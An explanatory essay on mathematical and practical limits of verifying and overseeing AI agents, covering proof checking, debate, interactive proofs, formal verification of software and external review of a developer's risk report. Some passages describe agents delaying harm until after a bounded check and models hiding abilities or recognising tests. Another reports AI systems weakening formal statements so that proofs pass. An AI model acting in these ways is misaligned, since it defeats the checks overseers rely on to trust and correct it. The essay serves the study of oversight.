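Nayebi extends the result to agents and verifiers with an oracle, an imaginary device that answers certain undecidable questions. No program with such an oracle can predict every agent that has the same oracle. A program with an oracle for the halting problem could, however, tell whether any agent without an oracle will ever misbehave. Real agents have no oracle, so this extension adds nothing to the limit on verifying them.

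If the verifier asks only whether the agent can misbehave within a fixed number of steps H, the question is decidable. Nayebi states that a randomised program can answer it in time that grows polynomially with the length of the agent's description and some privacy settings. The developer could also give a *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces the verifier that the agent is safe without revealing anything else, such as its weights. Nayebi suggests that this would be practical for texts of the length developers use in safety tests, which run to thousands of tokens.

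The limit has to cover the agent's computing time as well as its number of actions. Otherwise an agent could run P before its first action and misbehave if P halts, which would make the question undecidable even for H = 1.

The claim about speed is also doubtful, because Nayebi counts an agent as safe only if its probability of misbehaving is exactly zero. Consider an agent that guesses a random solution to a hard logical puzzle and misbehaves only if the guess is right. To decide whether the probability is zero, the verifier has to find out whether the puzzle has any solution. A fast method for doing this in every case would also solve many other hard problems, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists. Random tests can establish something weaker, that misbehavior is probably rare. If an agent misbehaves in one run out of a thousand, 3,000 runs will reveal it with a probability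 of about 95%, but they would almost certainly miss a one-in-a-trillion chance of misbehaving.

A check of H steps also does not cover step H + 1, and an agent that counts its steps can wait until then to cause harm. The verifier can repeat the check from the agent's current state before allowing another H steps, and switch the agent off if the check fails. This works only if the agent can still be switched off and the harm has not already become unavoidable.

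Nayebi considers three ways to respond to the general limit: restrict agents to a class that a program can check, accept statistical guarantees, or combine incentives, detection and response. Nayebi thinks developers are unlikely to restrict agents this way and chooses the other two. But a guard like the one on the motor restricts only the agent's access to dangerous actions, so developers can use one without making the agent less general.

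## Do the limits bind a person or an AI that oversees another AI?

The guard on the motor is a very simple overseer. It compares a number with 50, which requires no assumptions about the model that chose the number. Other overseers have to judge claims that are harder to check, such as an AI's claim that a program it wrote will never delete a file. Even if the AI supplies a proof, the overseer still has to decide which assumptions to accept before believing it.

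### What an overseer must assume

Suppose the AI has proved A, "program p never deletes a file", in a theory T that contains Q. Because A is a Π1 sentence, the overseer only needs T to be consistent to conclude that A is true. If p ever deleted a file, the steps of that run would give a proof in T that it did, so T would be inconsistent.

The overseer doesn't need to know that T is sound or that the AI is honest. A dishonest AI can submit an invalid proof, which the checker rejects, or a valid one, in which case A is true.

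The overseer can use a stronger theory to prove that the AI's theory T is consistent. The stronger theory could be ZF if the AI works in PA, or T with Con(T) as an extra axiom. In that theory, a single proof also shows that every Π1 theorem of T is true. The overseer could therefore let the AI act for a year on proofs that nobody else will read, as long as each action depends only on Π1 theorems.

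A consistent theory can prove a false Σ1 sentence, so consistency is not enough to trust a proof that "the backup will eventually finish". The overseer can instead ask for a specific bound, such as "the backup finishes within a million steps", and check it by running the backup. Similarly, if the AI has to state a deadline, which engineers usually want anyway, "every request eventually gets an answer" becomes a Π1 sentence such as "every request gets an answer within a thousand steps".

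### When Löb's theorem returns

Suppose the overseer is an AI that accepts only what T proves, and the AI it oversees also uses T. Like a parent agent approving a child, the overseer can use any proof it receives before the other AI acts. But the Löbian obstacle returns if it has to approve actions before the proofs behind them exist. This holds even if all the claims are Π1 sentences, because trusting T's proofs of such sentences in general requires Con(T).

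But overseers have two advantages over parents. The first is that an overseer can usually stay and check each proof as it arrives, though this causes some delay, whereas a parent may no longer be running when its child acts. If delay is impossible, as on a space probe hours away by radio, the designers can give the overseer Con(T) as an extra axiom. The second advantage is that a single overseer needs only one such axiom, while a line of successors uses one up at every generation.

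A human overseer who trusts T also relies on a premise that T doesn't prove, since Lucas's argument failed to show that people can simply see that a theory is consistent.

### Does every supervisor need a supervisor?

Gumbau Mezquita argues that one AI cannot solve the problem of verifying another, because any supervisor able to audit a general AI must itself be a general AI. The argument concerns *scalable oversight*, methods that let people or weaker systems supervise stronger ones. Gumbau Mezquita imagines a tower of supervisors, each checking the one below. Every supervisor can carry out any computation and rewrites itself by a rule that would make some correct programs incorrect. No general method can determine whether such a rewrite preserves a supervisor's correctness. The same problem applies to any supervisor added on top, and nothing checks the top supervisor in a finite tower.

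The theorem assumes that every supervisor is general and rewrites itself. Gumbau Mezquita defends this assumption by arguing that a supervisor that checks only a fixed set of inputs will miss changes that affect other inputs, while one strong enough to catch such changes will be as hard to verify as the AI.

Two kinds of overseer avoid the dilemma. The first kind is a proof checker, which checks an argument that covers all inputs instead of examining them one by one. It also never rewrites itself, and it can be as short as HOL Light's kernel, so the tower can stop there. Gumbau Mezquita grants that checking an attached proof stays fast, but says the AI must then forgo safe actions whose proofs are too complex. The second kind is a monitor that sees every command the AI issues. It sees the results of whatever inputs actually occur, so it doesn't depend on inputs chosen beforehand.

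Gumbau Mezquita also warns that if a system starts running its new version before the check is complete, an unverified program is in control for a while. A developer can prevent this by keeping the old version running until the check is finished.

The tower argument is right that checking has to end somewhere. The last checker relies on hardware and axioms that it has not verified, and the same is true when engineers check a bridge design. This is a reason to end the chain with something small that many people can examine, instead of another large model.

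### Must a checker be as complex as what it checks?

Another argument is that effective safety checks have to be as complex as the system they check. People who make it often cite a 1970 paper by Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby, *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. In the paper, a regulator responds to the state of a system, and the state and the response together produce an outcome. A good regulator makes the outcome as predictable as possible. Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest good regulators always respond to the same state in the same way.

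That is all "model" means in the theorem. A thermostat that turns the heating on below 20 degrees and off otherwise is a model of the room in this sense, although it has only two responses and the room contains about 10^27 molecules. The theorem sets no minimum for the regulator's complexity.

Ashby's earlier *law of requisite variety* comes closer to supporting the argument. Suppose that, for any fixed response, different disturbances always lead to different outcomes. A regulator with 10 responses that faces 100 disturbances then can't reduce the number of possible outcomes below 10. To guarantee a single outcome, it would need 100 responses.

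An overseer that can block an action does not meet the law's condition. The guard on the motor turns every speed above 50 into 0, so one response deals with infinitely many disturbances. The guard can also allow a range of outcomes instead of having to force a single one. The law is more relevant when an overseer has to counter an action it can't block, as when each attack on a computer network needs its own defence.

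### Finding a proof and checking it

Checking a proof can be far easier than finding one. *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company's model Claude produced the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, working largely on its own for 11 days. Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. Andrew Wiles's original proof was 129 pages long, and people needed months to verify it. A reader who trusts Lean's kernel doesn't have to read any of Claude's proof and only has to confirm that the one-line final statement and the definitions it uses are the right ones.

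The same holds for proofs about software, barring bugs in the proof checker's kernel. Kleppmann (2025) therefore writes in *Prediction* that he would rather have AI-written code with a proof than handwritten code.

Sometimes even the shortest known proof is too long for any computer to read. An *interactive proof*, an idea from the 1980s, can still help. The overseer, called the verifier, asks an untrusted prover a series of partly random questions. Suppose the prover claims that a polynomial g in 100 variables adds up to C over all 2^100 ways of setting each variable to 0 or 1. Adding the values directly would take more than 10^30 steps. The verifier can do this instead:

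1. Ask for the total as a polynomial h in the first variable alone, with the other 99 variables summed over 0 and 1. Check that h(0) + h(1) = C.
2. Choose a random number r. The prover now has to show that the total is h(r) when the first variable is r.
3. Repeat this for each of the other variables.
4. After 100 rounds, every variable has a number and there is nothing left to add. Calculate that one value of g and compare it with the prover's last claim.

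If C is wrong, the prover must send a wrong polynomial to pass the check in step 1. Two different polynomials of degree 3 agree at no more than three points, so a random r almost always leaves the prover with another false claim to defend. If g has degree at most 3 in each variable and the arithmetic is modulo a prime of about a trillion, the chance that a false claim survives all 100 rounds is at most about 3 in 10 billion.

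In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund and others, showed that such conversations let a fast verifier check the answer to any problem in PSPACE, the problems a program can solve with a moderate amount of memory. Gumbau Mezquita claims that checking even one finite machine can be PSPACE-hard. A supervisor that couldn't do such a check alone may be able to do it quickly by questioning a prover, if it accepts a tiny chance of error. The prover still has to solve the problem, which may take more computation than any real machine can manage.

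### Debate between two AIs

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate*, in which two AIs defend opposite answers and a person judges who won. The judge can be much weaker than the debaters, because each debater has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

Suppose one AI says a program deletes a certain file within a trillion steps, and the other denies it. The first AI states what the program's memory contains halfway through. If the second agrees, they disagree about the second half of the run; otherwise, they disagree about the first half. Each round halves the disputed part. After 40 rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge can run. A debater that has run the program correctly will always win.

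Irving and colleagues showed that in theory, if both sides play optimally, debate lets a fast judge settle any question in PSPACE. They also tested debate on images of handwritten digits, with a judge program that saw only six pixels of each image. The judge identified 59.4% of the digits when the pixels were random and 88.9% when two debaters chose them. In a 2024 experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues, human judges answered questions about stories they hadn't read. They were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one.

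The theory runs into difficulty when a dishonest debater presents a long argument without knowing where its mistake is. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false but be unable to find the faulty step. In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a different form of debate to deal with this. One AI breaks its claim into smaller claims, and the other gives a probability for each instead of having to name the faulty one. They proved that the honest side can win with about as much computation as its opponent. The proof assumes that small errors in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't greatly change the probability of the conclusion.

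In 2026 Brown-Cohen, Irving and others studied how much of a debate the judge has to read. For a calculation by a circuit with s logic gates, about log₂ s + 3 bits are enough. One debater writes down the value at every gate, and the other points to a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads only the address of that gate, its two inputs and its output. For a circuit with a trillion gates, that is about 43 bits.

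These theorems assume that the judge never gets the last small step wrong and that the question breaks down into such steps. Unlike a dispute about a program's run, a dispute about whether a new law would be fair may not break down this way, and then only experiments can show whether debate helps.

### Confirming that a program halts

A verifier can even get help with the halting problem. In 2020 Zhengfeng Ji, Anand Natarajan, Thomas Vidick, John Wright and Henry Yuen proved the theorem MIP* = RE. In its setup, a verifier questions two provers who can't communicate, much as police question two suspects in separate rooms. The provers share entangled quantum particles, which let them coordinate their answers in ways otherwise impossible.

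*There is a fast procedure for questioning the provers about any given program. If the program halts, they can always convince the verifier. If it never halts, they fail at least half the time, whatever they do.*

Repeating the procedure makes the chance of deception as small as one likes. The verifier's work depends on the length of the program, not on how long it runs. Even if a program halts only after more steps than there are atoms in the universe, a weak verifier could confirm that it halts without trusting either prover. Quantum tests make this possible by forcing the provers to generate most of the questions themselves, which leaves the verifier little to do.

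This result shows that an overseer can confirm some claims it couldn't work out alone. If "this program will eventually delete a file" is true, the provers can convince the verifier of it, because it is a Σ1 sentence, like "this program halts". But safety claims are usually of the form "this program never deletes a file", and no such procedure can confirm every true claim of that form. If one could, a computer could recognise every program that runs forever by searching through the provers' possible strategies, and no computer can do that. The theorem also assumes that the provers have unlimited computing power, unlimited entanglement and perfect isolation, so it shows what verification can achieve in principle rather than how to build an overseer.

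### Proofs about real software

Formal verification of ordinary software used to take years of expert work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, has proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs it had found.

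The project started from existing *fuzz tests*, which run a library on huge numbers of random inputs to see whether it crashes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that 239 of these test programs exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, on every input under 64 MB. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs are about 180 million lines long and written for the proof assistant Rocq. The work exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

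Incompleteness couldn't have prevented these proofs. A claim about all inputs under 64 MB concerns a finite number of runs, so if every run exits normally, carrying out all the runs would in principle prove it. But the number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so Claude had to find arguments that cover all of them at once, like the proof that the motor's speed stays below 50.

The proofs don't cover larger inputs or uses of a library that its test program doesn't exercise. They also rely on mathematical descriptions of a RISC-V processor and of Linux, which may differ from the real ones. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, sees an advantage in the proofs being about compiled code, because nobody then has to trust the compiler, but he considers the remaining set of trusted descriptions still huge. He would like people to say which properties of software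 someone has proved instead of calling it "formally verified".

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

A proof checker confirms that a statement follows from certain definitions and axioms. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, stress that it cannot confirm that the definitions match the real program, or that the statement is what people wanted to know. (Their company sells verification services.)

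Researchers asked Claude to write a formal description of Etcd, a database that runs on several machines at once. Claude returned essentially the textbook version of the algorithm that Etcd uses. The description passed every automatic check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Across leading models, such descriptions scored nearly 100% for correct syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the program.

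In the other example, an AI system had to formalise the faulty step "3^x = 5, so 3^(x+2) = 51". The right answer is 45, because 3^(x+2) is nine times 3^x. The system's formal version required x to be zero or a positive whole number. No such number satisfies 3^x = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false step became provable. Tolmach and Klaus warn that an AI rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement in this way.

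Even a careful proof can depend on many assumptions. The Ethereum Foundation examined the verification of SP1, a system that produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. SP1's developers assumed that Lean's kernel, their extraction tool and their translation of the official processor specification were correct. They also assumed that memory behaves consistently and that the part that joins separately verified components works properly.

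The overseer therefore has to read the statement and its assumptions, even if a machine checks the proof. This is easy for Fermat's Last Theorem, much harder for software, and harder still for a claim such as "this AI does no harm".

### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers hope to make powerful AI safe by using the fact that proofs are easier to check than to find. In 2023 Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued that people could rely on machines they don't understand if those machines came with proofs that a simple program can check. In 2024 David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues developed a similar idea called *guaranteed safe AI*. It combines a mathematical model of how an AI's actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the model. The proof may be probabilistic,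 showing for example that the chance of a serious accident is below one in a million per year.

The main criticism of these proposals is about modeling the physical world, not about Gödel or Turing. Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that proofs are about symbols, and that for the most serious threats nobody has a good enough model of the world, or enough measurements of it, for a proof to be reassuring. Proving that a new molecule is harmless, for instance, would require a far better model of the human body than any that exists.

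Supporters can reply that a model doesn't have to be complete if its assumptions are cautious. Engineers can prove that a train will stop in time by assuming the worst grip the rails might offer, without knowing the actual grip. This works where the physics is well understood and people agree on what counts as an accident. The reply is least convincing for an AI that talks to people, since no one has a cautious model of everything a conversation might lead to.

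### Networks that are too large to check

Proving how a neural network will behave can take too much computation to be practical. Guy Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that for a common type of network, deciding whether any input within a given range leads to a forbidden output is NP-complete. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method solves every problem of this kind. Katz and colleagues still verified properties of networks designed to prevent aircraft collisions, which had 300 units each, whereas large language models have many millions. Each unit has two modes, so 300 units have 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90, combinations, but their method could rule out most of these without checking each one.

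The gap between finding a proof and checking it also helps less here. An input that produces a forbidden output is short, easily checked evidence that the network is unsafe. If no such input exists, the shortest proof of this may be enormous, and most computer scientists expect it to be for some networks. An interactive proof could reduce the verifier's work but not the prover's.

All these questions are decidable, so the obstacle is the amount of computation.

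### Errors that both sides share

When there is no proof, developers often use one AI model to judge another. Suppose two judges each miss one mistake in ten. If their errors are independent, both will miss only one in a hundred, but if they miss the same mistakes, the second judge adds nothing. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the errors of more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. Random errors on questions with four options would match a third of the time.

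Shared errors can affect formal proofs too. If one model writes a program, its specification and the proof, a single misunderstanding can end up in all three, and the proof checker will not detect it. A second model may also miss it. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which language models reviewed specifications that other models had written, and missed a quarter of the faulty ones. Models also judge their own answers leniently, which makes the problem worse.

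The evidence that today's most capable models are safe to use consists mostly of tests, monitoring and experience. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) relies on such evidence to argue that its models are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by pursuing harmful goals of their own. The report lists among its limitations that models may have stronger hidden abilities than Anthropic believes, and may recognise more often than it believes that they are being tested. It also includes Claude's review of the assessment, which covers Claude itself.

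METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this part of the report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, concluded that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

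METR doubts the quality of the evidence, which better tests and monitoring could improve. Those doubts would remain even if every relevant question about the models were decidable. The reviewers also had limited access, as they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact or veto their review, but it redacted nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.
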